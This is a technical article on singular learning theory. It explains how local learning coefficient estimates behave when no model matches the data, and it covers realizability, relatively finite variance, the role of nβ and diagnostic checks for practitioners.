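# Learning coefficient estimates when no model matches the data: realizability, the true distribution and the choice of n

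## The learning coefficient, its estimator and the places where n appears

The learning coefficient measures how tightly the data constrain a model's parameters near the best fit. It comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed from around 2000 for models in which many different parameter settings give the same predictions. Neural networks are the best-known example. Many combinations of a trained network's weights can shift with almost no change in the loss, so the number of weights overstates the model's complexity. The learning coefficient corrects for this. Researchers now estimate a local version of it at successive points in training. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) cites several studies in which changes in the estimate accompanied qualitative changes in a network's behaviour.

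### Models, losses and the true distribution

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions p(x|w), one for each value of a parameter vector w with d components. For a network that predicts y from x, w contains all the weights and the model is p(y|x, w). The theory assumes that the data X1, ..., Xn are independent draws from one fixed distribution q, called the true distribution.

Each parameter then has two losses. The population loss L(w) is the expected negative log likelihood of the model under q. Nobody can compute it exactly without knowing q. The empirical loss is the average over the n samples at hand:

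L_n(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(X_i|w)

For a language model this is the usual cross-entropy.

The population loss is L(w) = S + K(w), where S is the entropy of the true distribution q and K(w) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from q to the model at w. S is the same for every w. K(w) is never negative, and it is zero only where the model equals q. We call q realizable if this happens for some parameter and unrealizable otherwise. When q is unrealizable, an optimal parameter w0 is one that minimizes L over the model's parameters.

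Whether the case is regular or singular is a separate matter that depends on the shape of L at its minimum. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) defines the case as regular if there is a single optimal parameter w0 and the Hessian of L there (the matrix of second derivatives) is positive definite. The loss then rises quadratically from w0 in every direction. All other cases are singular. Neural networks are singular, for instance, because swapping two hidden units changes w but not the function. Many papers apply these terms to a model without reference to q. Watanabe's usage is more helpful here because how degenerate a network is can depend on the data it has to fit.

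### Counting the parameters that are nearly optimal

Let V(ε) be the volume of the set of parameters whose population loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε goes to zero, V(ε) behaves like a constant times ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient.

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples with two parameters and different learning coefficients. If L = w1² + w2², the parameters within ε of the minimum loss form a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1. If L = w1²w2⁴, the loss is zero along both axes, and the near-optimal region is a thickened cross. Within the square where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1, integration gives an area of 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The first term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/4. Reducing ε by a factor of 10,000 shrinks the disc's area by the same factor but the cross's area only about tenfold.

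In a regular model with d parameters, the volume of the near-optimal region scales as ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. How steeply K rises from its minimum changes only the constant in front. Singular models typically have a lower λ. For example, Watanabe works through a small neural network with parameters a, b and c for which K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. Its learning coefficient is 3/4, half that of a regular model with three parameters. When ε is small, λ is also the number of extra bits needed to specify the near-optimal region after halving ε.

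A pure power of ε does not always suffice. For L = u²v² the same integration gives 4√ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)), which has λ = 1/2 and an additional logarithm. The general law is

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

where the whole number m is the multiplicity. It counts how many directions tie for the smallest exponent, once a change of coordinates has turned the excess loss into a product of powers. In u²v² the two directions tie and m = 2. In w1²w2⁴ the fourth power wins alone and m = 1.

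A theorem on singularities that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 guarantees that suitable coordinates exist for the analytic losses that the theory covers, but they can be hard to find. Exact values are available for deep linear networks, which multiply their input by a series of weight matrices with no nonlinearity in between, and *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm for any polynomial in two variables. Transformers are far from either case, so researchers estimate their learning coefficients instead.

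Training also produces a single parameter, which may be far from any global optimum. Lau and colleagues therefore restrict the volume to a small ball around a local minimum w* of the population loss. The exponent there is the local learning coefficient (LLC), provided that no equally good parameter in the ball is more degenerate than w*. The global learning coefficient is the smallest LLC among the global minima. Lau and colleagues also prove that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates does not affect the LLC, because it stretches volumes only by bounded factors, which cannot alter the exponent. Hessian-based measures of flatness lack this property, and rescaling a network's weights can change them arbitrarily.

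### From the free energy to an estimator

So far λ is pure geometry. It matters to statistics because it governs the free energy, the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood:

F_n = −log ∫ exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw

Here φ is the prior distribution over parameters. The free energy is low when the prior puts plenty of weight on parameters that fit the data well. For large n Watanabe gives the expansion

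F_n = nL_n(w0) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O(1)

in which the last term stands for a random remainder that stays bounded as n grows. A rough argument shows where the logarithms come from. The integrand is close to its peak only where the excess loss is below about 1/n. The integral is therefore roughly exp(−nL_n(w0)) times V(1/n), and V(1/n) is proportional to n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1). Taking the negative logarithm gives the three leading terms. In the regular case λ log n becomes (d/2) log n, the familiar penalty in the Bayesian information criterion. The expansion has a local counterpart, with w* in place of w0 and the integral confined to the ball. The proof of either needs a condition called relatively finite variance, which can fail when the true distribution is unrealizable. Algebraic geometers reach the same pair of numbers by another road: *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional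 singularities* (2026) states the expansion with λ and m as the smallest pole of a zeta function and the order of that pole.

One could estimate the learning coefficient by subtracting nL_n(w0) from F_n and dividing by log n, but the integral that defines F_n is intractable for a network of any realistic size. To avoid computing it, Watanabe raises the likelihood to a power β, the inverse temperature. This gives the tempered posterior, a distribution over parameters proportional to φ(w) exp(−nβL_n(w)). At β = 1 it is the ordinary Bayesian posterior, and smaller values spread it further from the optimum. The free energy F_n equals the average of nL_n(w) under the tempered posterior, integrated over β from 0 to 1. By the mean value theorem, that average equals F_n at a single β, which Watanabe shows approaches 1/log n. The average at β = 1/log n is the widely applicable Bayesian information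 criterion (WBIC). It matches the two leading terms of the free energy, so one can approximate F_n with one sampling run at a single temperature.

Lau and colleagues carry this over to a trained network. They sample from a tempered posterior that a Gaussian term holds near w*:

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

and their LLC estimate is

λ̂(w*) = nβ (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*))

where E denotes the average over that distribution and β = 1/log n. In words: disturb the parameter in the way the posterior allows, see how much the loss goes up on average, and multiply by nβ. The number γ sets the strength of the pull towards w*. The Gaussian is a convenient substitute for the sharp-edged ball, and that the substitution leaves λ unchanged for suitable γ is a conjecture of Lau and colleagues, with no proof so far.

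The average itself has to come from a sampler. The usual choice is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which starts at w* and repeatedly applies the step

Δw = (η/2)[−nβ∇L_b(w) + γ(w* − w)] + noise

where L_b is the loss on a random minibatch of b samples, η is the step size and the noise is Gaussian with variance η in each coordinate. The gradient pulls the parameter downhill, the noise pushes it about, and after an initial stretch that the user discards, the losses along the path supply the average. Each step costs about as much as a training step. No theorem guarantees that this works for networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that the existing convergence proofs restrict how fast the gradient may grow, whereas the loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N and breaks the restriction as soon as N exceeds 1. The evidence in its favour is empirical.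 Lau and colleagues generated random deep linear networks with between about a thousand and 100 million parameters, ran chains of 10,000 to 50,000 steps, and got estimates that tracked the known coefficients closely. That is good evidence about the sampler. It says much less about data that the model cannot reproduce, because in those experiments the true distribution was itself a deep linear network and hence realizable.

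### Why the formula returns λ

There is a more direct way to understand the formula than through the WBIC derivation, and it also clarifies the role of n.

Suppose the sampler could use the population loss itself, with a flat prior near w* and multiplicity 1. Write k for the excess loss L(w) − L(w*). By the definition of λ, the volume of parameters with excess loss below k grows as k^λ, so the density of parameters at excess loss k is proportional to k^(λ−1). The tempered posterior multiplies this density by exp(−nβk). Now measure the excess loss in units of 1/(nβ) by setting s = nβk. The density of s is

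s^(λ−1) e^(−s) / Γ(λ)

which is the Gamma distribution with shape λ and scale 1. Its mean is Γ(λ+1)/Γ(λ) = λ. So nβ times the average excess loss is λ, and this is exactly what the estimator computes. Watanabe's own proof passes through the same two gamma integrals.

The quadratic bowl L = w1² + w2² is an easy check on the estimator. Its tempered posterior is a Gaussian with variance 1/(2nβ) in each direction, so the average loss is 1/(nβ) and the estimate is 1. Making one direction a hundred times steeper doesn't change the estimate, because the posterior narrows in that direction enough to keep the average loss the same. Each quadratic direction contributes 1/2 to the estimate, and a direction in which the loss rises as a fourth power contributes 1/4.

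A Gamma distribution with shape λ and scale 1 has variance λ, so λ can also be estimated from the variance of the sampled losses. Cai (2026) develops this approach in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, building on earlier work by Toru Imai.

The argument is exact only in the limit of large nβ, because at finite nβ the sampled parameters reach regions where the power law no longer describes the volume. Convergence is very slow when the multiplicity m is above 1. In the expansion given in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), the scaled excess loss is lower than λ by about (m−1)/log(nβ). Cai calculates numerically that for the loss u²v², where λ = 1/2, the target of the estimate at nβ = 10,000 is 0.43 when the localizing Gaussian has a width of 2. This shortfall would remain even with a perfect sampler and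 unlimited data.

### Three roles for one letter

In the standard recipe, n appears in three places. It is the number of samples in the empirical loss L_n. It sets the temperature through β = 1/log n. It also multiplies the loss in the exponent of the sampled distribution and the loss difference in the estimate. When n is the size of a fixed dataset, it has the same value in all three places, so there is no need to distinguish them. With a million samples, β is about 0.072 and nβ is about 72,400. With a hundred thousand, nβ is about 8,700.

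But the three don't have to go together. In the formulas, β always appears multiplied by n, so the sampled distribution, the SGLD step and the prefactor all depend on the product nβ. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) makes the same observation and treats β as a multiplier on the effective size of the dataset, so setting β = 2 would amount to updating on every sample twice. In the Gamma argument, too, 1/(nβ) is the only scale, and it determines how far above the minimum the sampled losses typically lie.

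What is left for n to do, once nβ has a value, is to determine how closely L_n follows L. When relatively finite variance holds, the excess empirical loss at a nearby parameter differs from the excess population loss k by a random amount of order √(k/n). Multiply by nβ, and in the units of the Gamma argument the clean value s becomes

s − √(βs) ξ

where ξ is a random term of order one that depends on which samples happened to arrive. At β = 1 this disturbance is as large as the quantity of interest, and more data never make it go away. That is the reason for tempering. At β = 1/log n the factor √β does go to zero, though slowly: it is still 0.27 with a million samples. If one instead holds nβ at 300, then β is 300/n, and the factor drops from 0.17 at ten thousand samples to 0.017 at a million. In the limit the estimate depends on the population loss, on w*, on γ and on nβ. The sample size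 has vanished from it.

So a report that gives n but not nβ omits the more important number. Practice now largely reflects this. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) notes that researchers moved away from β = 1/log n because SGLD behaves better at other temperatures. DevInterp, a widely used package for these estimates, takes the product as a single argument called nbeta. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists one setting, nβ = 300, for sampling around a reward model that its researchers fine-tuned from Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Under the rule β = 1/log n, that value would correspond to a dataset of roughly 2,300 examples.

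Someone with a trained network and a working sampler must therefore still decide whether the theory applies to their network and data, and which n to use in the formula. The derivation assumed independent samples, a local minimum of the population loss and relatively finite variance, and Lau and colleagues say it is unclear whether the last assumption is reasonable for real data. The formula also requires a value for the product nβ, but a language model trained on each token once has no fixed dataset to count, and it is not obvious whether a sample is a token or a whole context, the fixed-length sequence that serves as one training example.

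## Telling which theoretical case a model and its data fall into

Whether the theory covers a given network depends on whether some parameter reproduces the true distribution and whether the population loss has a single minimum with positive curvature in every direction. These two conditions give four cases, and a very small regression model can illustrate all four.

Suppose the input x has a standard Gaussian distribution and the output y is Gaussian noise with mean zero, independent of x. In the model, y is Gaussian with mean θx and variance 1. If θ is a single weight, the population loss has its minimum at θ = 0 and rises from there as θ²/2, so the case is regular. Writing the weight as a product, θ = uv, turns the model into a linear network with one hidden unit. The excess loss is then u²v²/2, so every point with u = 0 or v = 0 is optimal and the case is singular. Both versions are realizable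 if y has variance 1, because the model matches the true distribution exactly at θ = 0, but neither is if y has variance 4, because the model's variance is always 1.

| | Regular | Singular |
|---|---|---|
| **Realizable** | One weight, noise variance 1 | Two weights multiplied, noise variance 1; a network trained on another network's outputs |
| **Unrealizable** | One weight, noise variance 4 (a Gaussian with the wrong variance) | Two weights multiplied, noise variance 4; reduced rank regression on a map of too high a rank; an image or language model on real data |

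Reduced rank regression fits a linear map as the product of two narrow matrices. It is singular for the same reason the product uv is. It is unrealizable when the true map has a higher rank than the narrow matrices allow.

### Placing a real network

The column is easy to determine for neural networks. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) note in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* that in a feedforward network of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged), the Hessian of the Kullback-Leibler divergence is degenerate at every parameter that reproduces the true distribution. Doubling the weights into a hidden unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the function unchanged, so the divergence is always flat in some direction.

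Comparing a model's loss with another model's can show which row it belongs in. The population loss equals S, the entropy of the true distribution, only where the model reproduces that distribution, and is higher otherwise. So if another model reaches a lower population loss on the same data, the first model has not reproduced the true distribution. Held-out losses are good evidence of this, provided both models score the same data in the same units. Larger language models routinely reach lower losses than smaller ones, so nearly every language model that people study belongs in the lower row.

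For the LLC, realizability depends on whether the trained parameter w* reproduces the true distribution, because Lau and colleagues treat the ball around w* as the whole parameter space. If w* is a local minimum with a loss above S, then no parameter in the ball reproduces the true distribution, and the local problem is unrealizable even if a perfect parameter exists elsewhere. A student network that learns from a teacher's outputs is therefore in the realizable case only if training has found a perfect copy of the teacher. The noise has to match too. A student that assumes Gaussian noise of variance 1 is unrealizable if the teacher's outputs have noise of variance 4, though the toy model suggests that this sort of error is harmless.

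### Essential uniqueness, relatively finite variance and renormalizability

Let p0 be the distribution at an optimal parameter w0, and define

f(x, w) = log [p0(x) / p(x|w)]

The function f is the increase in the loss on one sample x when the parameter moves from w0 to w. Its expectation under the true distribution, E[f], is the excess population loss L(w) − L(w0), which is never negative, but f can have either sign on an individual sample.

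Essential uniqueness means that all optimal parameters give the same distribution p0. It can hold even when many weight settings compute the same function. It fails when different distributions in the model tie for the best fit to the true distribution, because f then depends on which one we choose as p0.

Relatively finite variance adds a bound on the fluctuations of f. There must be a constant C such that, for every w near the optimal set,

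E[f²] ≤ C · E[f]

Some papers put the constant on the other side. Hitchcock and Hoogland, like Lau and colleagues, list essential uniqueness and this inequality as two requirements under one name. But the inequality implies essential uniqueness, as Troiani and Murfet (2026) point out in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*. At a second optimal parameter the right-hand side is zero, so f must be zero on every sample that the true distribution can produce.

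The toy model shows how C depends on the noise variance. The log-likelihood ratio is f = −θxy + θ²x²/2, so E[f] = θ²/2 and, with noise variance σ², E[f²] = σ²θ² + ¾θ⁴. The ratio E[f²]/E[f] is therefore 2σ² + (3/2)θ². As θ approaches the optimum, this ratio tends to 2 when the noise variance is 1 and to 8 when it is 4. The same calculation holds with θ replaced by uv, so the unrealizable singular version also satisfies the condition, but with a larger constant.

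The third condition comes from Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory*. The true distribution and the model are renormalizable if there is a constant A > 0 such that, for all w whose distribution is close enough to p0,

L(w) − L(w0) ≥ A · D(p0 ‖ p_w)

where p_w is the model's distribution at w and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. In words: whenever the model's distribution moves away from the best fit, the loss must go up by at least a fixed fraction of the distance moved. The name comes from physics, where a system is renormalizable if rescaling it reveals a universal law.

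### From renormalizability to the variance bound

Watanabe's derivation is short. By definition D(p0 ‖ p_w) is the integral of p0·f. Since p_w = p0·e^(−f) and both densities integrate to one, the integral of p0·(e^(−f) − 1) is zero, and adding it changes nothing:

D(p0 ‖ p_w) = ∫ p0(x) (f + e^(−f) − 1) dx

The bracket is never negative, and for small f it is close to f²/2. So as long as f stays within fixed limits, the bracket is at least B·f² for some B > 0. Combining this with renormalizability gives

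L(w) − L(w0) ≥ AB ∫ p0(x) f(x, w)² dx

This is nearly the bound above, except that the integral averages f² over p0, while relatively finite variance concerns the average over the true distribution q. If q is at most M times p0 everywhere, the bound follows with C = M/(AB). Such an M exists for a classifier or a language model with a finite vocabulary and bounded weights, because its output probabilities cannot fall below some positive value. For long contexts, the M obtained this way can be extremely large, so this argument shows that C exists but gives no useful idea of its size.

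The realizable case now follows immediately, because q = p0, so the excess loss is D(p0 ‖ p_w) and A = M = 1. Near the optimum, B can be arbitrarily close to 1/2, so the ratio E[f²]/E[f] tends to 2. For Gaussian noise, f is unbounded, so the moments have to be computed directly. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* finds E[f²] = K(2 + K) for a realizable Gaussian model, where K is the excess loss. The bound therefore holds with C equal to 2 plus the largest value of K on the parameter set.

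The regular case doesn't require a separate assumption of renormalizability. Positive curvature makes the excess loss at least c‖w − w0‖² near the single optimum w0. The function f is zero at w0 and changes smoothly with w, so E[f²] is at most a constant times ‖w − w0‖² there. E[f²] is therefore at most a constant times the excess loss, whether or not q is realizable.

The same argument covers some singular models. If w affects the model's distribution only through a quantity θ = h(w), and the problem is regular with θ as the parameter, then both inequalities hold with ‖θ − θ0‖ in place of ‖w − w0‖, and so does the bound. One example is the model with θ = uv. Another is a deep linear network without a bottleneck that minimizes squared error, because its loss is a quadratic function of the overall matrix even if the noise model is wrong or the true function is not linear. The argument no longer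 works with a bottleneck, as in reduced rank regression, because the available matrices form a curved set.

The condition can fail only in the unrealizable singular case, and Watanabe remarked in 2012 that it does not hold there in general. It can fail only if the model's distribution can move away from p0 while the loss hardly rises. This is impossible if p0 is the truth, because the rise in loss then measures how far the distribution is from p0. If p0 is only the closest available distribution to the truth, the model may be able to reach distributions that differ from p0 but are wrong by almost the same amount. Image and language models on real data belong to this case. Their distributions can move in an enormous number of directions, and no general theorem rules out one in which the loss hardly rises.

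### What the condition buys

In the coordinates u that Hironaka's theorem supplies, the excess loss is a product of even powers, u1^(2k1) ··· ud^(2kd), or u^(2k) for short. The theorem deals with the average of f and leaves the fluctuations of f from sample to sample unconstrained. The variance bound constrains them. Since E[f²] ≤ C·u^(2k), the function f has to vanish wherever u^k does, and at least as fast. One can therefore divide by u^k and write

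f(x, u) = u^k a(x, u)

with a function a(x, u) that stays well behaved at the singularity. The toy model is already in suitable coordinates. Its excess loss is u²v²/2, and f = uv(−xy + uvx²/2). The factor uv, which makes the loss vanish, comes out of every sample's log likelihood ratio, and what remains in the bracket is finite even where the axes cross.

Summing over n samples gives Watanabe's expression for the excess empirical loss times n:

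n u^(2k) − √n u^k ξ_n(u)

The first term is the population part. In the second, ξ_n(u) is a random function that converges to a Gaussian process as n grows, so its typical size stays the same. Apart from ξ_n itself, both terms depend on n and u only through √n u^k. The population term dominates if the excess loss is many times 1/n, and the noise dominates if it is far below 1/n. This holds for any shape of singularity, which is why the free energy expansion always has the same form. It also explains why an excess empirical loss of k (here a loss, not the exponent) has noise of order √(k/n). The argument for tempering relies on this rate.

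The constant C determines how large the random term is. With a million samples and an excess loss of 0.0001, the population term is 100. In the toy model with matching noise, C is close to 2 and the random term has a standard deviation of √200, or about 14. With noise of variance 4, the standard deviation is 28. The larger random term is inconvenient but harmless in the limit, because both standard deviations shrink relative to the population term as n grows. If the variance bound fails, a(x, u) grows without bound near the optimum, and the random term can far exceed the population term even when the excess loss is well above 1/n.

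### The other assumptions

Besides the variance bound, the proofs need a compact parameter space whose boundary is given by analytic inequalities, and an optimal parameter in its interior. A network's weight space has no boundary, but this hardly matters for the LLC, because the ball around w* is compact and w* is at its centre. It matters more that the population loss may have no minimum. If every image has one correct label and a classifier gets them all right, scaling up the weights of its last layer always lowers the cross-entropy further. The population loss then approaches zero without reaching a minimum, and the trained parameter is just where training stopped.

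ReLU networks may not satisfy the analyticity assumption. The log likelihood ratio has to be an analytic function of w, meaning that a convergent power series represents it around each point, but the output of a ReLU unit has a kink where its input crosses zero. Averaging over inputs smooths the population loss somewhat but doesn't guarantee that it is analytic. Many current transformers avoid this problem because, as Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI safety*, they often use smooth activation functions such as GELU. The learning coefficient is still meaningful despite the kink. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, lists deep convolutional ReLU networks among the models whose learning coefficients researchers have derived.

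Along with analyticity, Lau and colleagues assume that f has finite moments of some order s ≥ 2, while Watanabe's 2012 paper uses s ≥ 6. The moment condition probably holds for a classifier whose output probabilities have a positive lower bound, but a regression model with heavy-tailed errors could violate it.

Hitchcock and Hoogland also list the requirement that every distribution in the model have the same support as the true distribution. Language models violate this requirement if it is taken literally, because they give every string of tokens a positive probability, and most strings are gibberish that nobody will ever write. Troiani and Murfet require only that the model give positive probability to whatever can occur, which a language model does.

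The theory also assumes that the samples are independent, but tokens within a text depend on each other, and so do passages from the same document. Watanabe's 2024 review partly defends the assumption. If the order of the samples carries no information, a theorem of de Finetti, Hewitt and Savage lets one treat them as independent draws from an unknown distribution that is itself random. Whole contexts from a thoroughly shuffled corpus nearly meet this condition. If a training run changes its data mixture halfway through, the order does carry information, and whoever makes the estimate must decide which mixture defines the population loss.

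The estimate can still be valid when an assumption is violated. Lau and colleagues stress that these conditions are sufficient but often unnecessary, and that one can relax most of them case by case. They single out the variance bound as conceptually significant.

### What researchers say about deep networks

Murfet and colleagues called realizability "critical to standard results" in singular learning theory, and referred readers to relatively finite variance for the case where it fails. Lau and colleagues assume relatively finite variance throughout, without assuming realizability. Relatively finite variance holds automatically for their deep linear networks and for any of their other networks that learned from a target model. They express doubt about it only for their experiments on real data.

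The doubtful experiments are also the ones whose estimates nobody can check against a known learning coefficient. No true value is available for the ResNet18 image classifier that Lau and colleagues trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset. They sensibly suggest comparing estimates between models in a shared context, but the theory behind such comparisons still rests on the assumption in doubt.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has made little progress on telling which case a model and its data fall into. Some of this work assumes realizability, including *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) and *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026). The second paper requires some parameter to do as well as the best of all measurable functions. Levine describes relatively finite variance as a "mild variance bound", but states it for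 a true distribution that the model represents exactly. The bound can be proved in that case, so calling it mild gives no information about real data.

Other papers allow the model to be wrong and assume the condition instead. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), which relates the learning coefficient to the length of compressed descriptions, lists it as a technical condition under which the Kullback-Leibler divergence behaves almost like a metric. Troiani and Murfet assume it in their free energy theorem. In economics, Jin's *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) studies people who learn from data with a misspecified model, and assumes both essential uniqueness and Watanabe's renormalizable condition. A supplement extends two of Jin's four main results to settings in which several distributions fit equally well, which suggests that essential uniqueness may be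 unnecessary for some purposes, such as finding where the posterior concentrates.

*PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) objects instead that the standard theory is asymptotic and often requires checking technical conditions after a change of coordinates that is hard to find. In response, it develops finite-sample bounds. These would be useful in practice, but they do not establish whether a transformer satisfies the variance bound on text.

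In his 2024 review, Watanabe starts from the premise that all models are wrong and calls for a theory that holds for any combination of truth, model and prior. He still adds the variance bound as a separate assumption, and warns that the free energy behaves differently without it. Relatively finite variance is therefore a working hypothesis for deep networks on real data, and anyone who reports an LLC estimate for such a network should say that they are assuming it.

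### What a practitioner can check

The quantities in the variance bound, E[f] and E[f²], are easy to estimate from the trained parameter w* and nearby parameters drawn by the sampler. With w* standing in for the optimum, the value of f for each example at a nearby w is the loss at w minus the loss at w*. The mean of these differences over the examples estimates E[f], and the mean of their squares estimates E[f²]. If the bound holds, the ratio E[f²]/E[f] should stay bounded as w approaches w*.

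The examples should be fresh, because w* has adapted to the training data, which makes the mean difference there too large. A clearly negative mean on fresh data shows that w* is not a minimum of the population loss. For a language model, one should sum the token losses over a whole context before squaring, since squaring token by token ignores the dependence between tokens.

Under realizability the ratio tends to 2 near w*, so a ratio that settles at another value there, such as 8 or 0.5, is evidence that the model is wrong. A wrong model can also give 2, so a ratio of 2 does not establish realizability. To look for a violation of the variance bound, one can repeat the sampling at increasing values of nβ, which brings the sampled parameters closer to w*. A ratio that levels off is consistent with the bound, and one that keeps climbing suggests that the bound may fail.

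The check is least precise when the excess loss is small, which is where it matters most. With N fresh examples, the relative error of the mean difference at a single parameter is about √(R/(N·E[f])), where R is the ratio and E[f] is the excess loss. For R = 2 and an excess loss of 0.1, getting the error down to 10% takes about 2,000 examples. At an excess loss of 0.001, it takes about 200,000.

A violation can also be hard to detect in a large network. Suppose a network has 200 ordinary quadratic directions, which give a learning coefficient of 100, and one bad direction in which the excess loss at distance t is t⁴/2 while the loss differences on single samples have a standard deviation of t. At nβ = 1,000, the bad direction raises the ratio from 2.1 to about 2.25, which is too little to notice. At nβ = 100,000, it raises the ratio from 2.0 to about 3.5. With millions of ordinary directions,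 the bad one would be undetectable at any practical setting.

Looking at one direction at a time is more revealing. For a small step along a direction v, the ratio is approximately 2(vᵀIv)/(vᵀJv), where I is the average outer product of the per-sample gradients at w* and J is the Hessian of the population loss. Watanabe uses the same two matrices, which are equal when the truth is realizable. The bound fails along any direction where vᵀJv is exactly zero but vᵀIv is not, because the population loss is flat to second order there while the per-sample losses still have nonzero slopes. Searching for such directions doesn't require storing either matrix, since automatic differentiation gives products of the Hessian with a vector, and vᵀIv is the average squared slope of the per-sample losses along v.

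Even this search cannot prove that the condition holds. The variance bound covers every parameter in a neighbourhood, but a sampler visits only a tiny fraction of them. The bound also allows any finite constant, so no finite list of ratios can contradict it, and a curvature that looks like zero may just be very small. Sampling near w* cannot show whether a different distribution elsewhere in the parameter space fits equally well. This does not affect the LLC, which depends only on the ball around w*, but it would affect an estimate of the global learning coefficient.

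## What the estimate converges to when the model is wrong but well behaved

When relatively finite variance holds, an LLC estimate converges to a learning coefficient even if the model cannot represent the true distribution. This coefficient is the volume exponent of the excess loss L(w) − L(w0), however large L(w0) is.

### The misfit cancels

The loss at an optimal parameter is the entropy S plus a misfit, L(w0) − S, that no choice of weights can remove. Both are constants, so neither affects how the volume V(ε) shrinks. Neither affects the estimate either, because the estimator subtracts the loss at w* before multiplying by nβ.

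In the toy regression with noise of variance 4, the misfit is (4 − 1 − log 4)/2, or about 0.81 nats per sample. The learning coefficient is still 1/2, as it is for noise of variance 1, but the estimate depends heavily on subtracting the right constant. With a million samples and nβ at 72,400, using S as the reference loss would make the estimate more than 58,000 too high.

A less trivial example is the small autoencoder in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau et al., 2023), which compresses six features into two hidden dimensions and cannot reconstruct them perfectly. Each feature has two weights and a bias, giving 18 parameters in total. Assuming relatively finite variance, the paper derives the local learning coefficients at critical points of the loss where the weight vectors form a regular polygon. The hexagon has a loss of 0.048 and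 a coefficient of 8.5. A pentagon whose unused sixth feature has a positive bias has a higher loss, 0.062, but the same coefficient. An ordinary pentagon has a loss of 0.069 and a coefficient of 7.

Each coefficient is half the number of parameter directions that change the loss. At the hexagon, only a rotation leaves the loss unchanged, so 17 of the 18 directions count. At the ordinary pentagon, the sixth feature's two weights and bias can also vary without changing the loss, which leaves 14.

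### Watanabe's theorem, term by term

Let β = β0/log n for some positive constant β0, and write E_β for the average over the tempered posterior. The main theorem of Watanabe's 2012 paper is

E_β[nL_n(w)] = nL_n(w0) + λ log n/β0 + U_n √(λ log n/(2β0)) + O_p(1)

The first term is n times the empirical loss at the best parameter. It contains the entropy and the misfit, and it grows in proportion to n. The second term is λ/β, which the estimator is meant to isolate. The third term is random through U_n, which has mean zero and a distribution that approaches a Gaussian as n grows. The last term is again a bounded remainder.

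To get the error of the estimate, set β0 = 1, subtract nL_n(w0) and multiply by β:

λ̂ = λ + U_n √(λ/(2 log n)) + O_p(1/log n)

The relative error from the random term is therefore U_n/√(2λ log n). If U_n is about 1 and there are a million samples, the error is about 22% for λ = 3/4 but only 2% for λ = 100. More data reduces the error very slowly, since going from a million samples to a trillion only divides it by √2.

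Watanabe proves that E[U_n²] is below 1 in the realizable case. The proof relies on the ratio E[f²]/E[f] tending to 2 near the optimum. This need not hold for a wrong model, so the theorem gives no bound on U_n there. But if the ratio tends to at most R on the optimal set, the same steps give E[U_n²] < R/2. A ratio of 8 would allow a typical error twice as large as the realizable bound does. A practitioner can measure this ratio on fresh examples near w* to get at least a rough idea of the error.

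In many models the random term vanishes. In Hironaka's coordinates, the noise in the empirical loss is proportional to u^k. If one of the directions that determine λ enters u^k with an odd power, the noise has opposite signs on the two sides of the optimum and averages out. Watanabe proves that U_n = 0 in this case, which includes all regular problems. In the small network with K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴, however, the coefficient comes from a fourth power in K, so the noise is proportional to a square and has the same sign on both sides.

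### Doing without the reference loss

The term nL_n(w0) is the same at every temperature. One can therefore remove it by sampling at two inverse temperatures β1 and β2, each a constant divided by log n, and subtracting:

λ̂ = (E_β1[nL_n(w)] − E_β2[nL_n(w)]) / (1/β1 − 1/β2)

Watanabe proves, as a corollary of the theorem, that this estimate converges to λ. It doesn't use the entropy or the loss at w0, so an error in that reference loss cannot affect it. One sampling run can be enough, because one can reweight the samples drawn at β1 to imitate samples drawn at β2.

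Murfet and colleagues extend the idea to five temperatures. They plot the average of nL_n(w) against 1/β and use the slope of the fitted line as their estimate of λ. The theorem predicts a nearly straight line, so the extra temperatures also provide a check. The fits for their ReLU networks had R² values of 0.98 or more, but the data came from a network inside the model.

### The reduced rank regression experiment

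Watanabe tested the two-temperature formula on reduced rank regressions that were too small, the right size and too large. These models have the form y = BAx plus noise, where the inner dimension H limits the rank of BA. Both x and y had six components, and the true map had rank 3. Watanabe generated 100 datasets of 500 samples each and fitted models with H from 1 to 6. He ran a Metropolis sampler at β = 1/log n, discarded the first 50,000 steps, and then kept 2,000 parameters, one every 100 steps. Reweighting these parameters gave the averages at β = 1.5/log n.

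| Model rank H | Half the parameter count | Theoretical λ | Multiplicity m | Mean estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unrealizable) | 6 | 5.5 | 1 | 5.50 | 0.19 |
| 2 (unrealizable) | 12 | 10 | 1 | 9.93 | 0.32 |
| 3 (true rank) | 18 | 13.5 | 1 | 13.44 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 24 | 15 | 2 | 14.69 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 30 | 16 | 1 | 15.74 | 0.66 |
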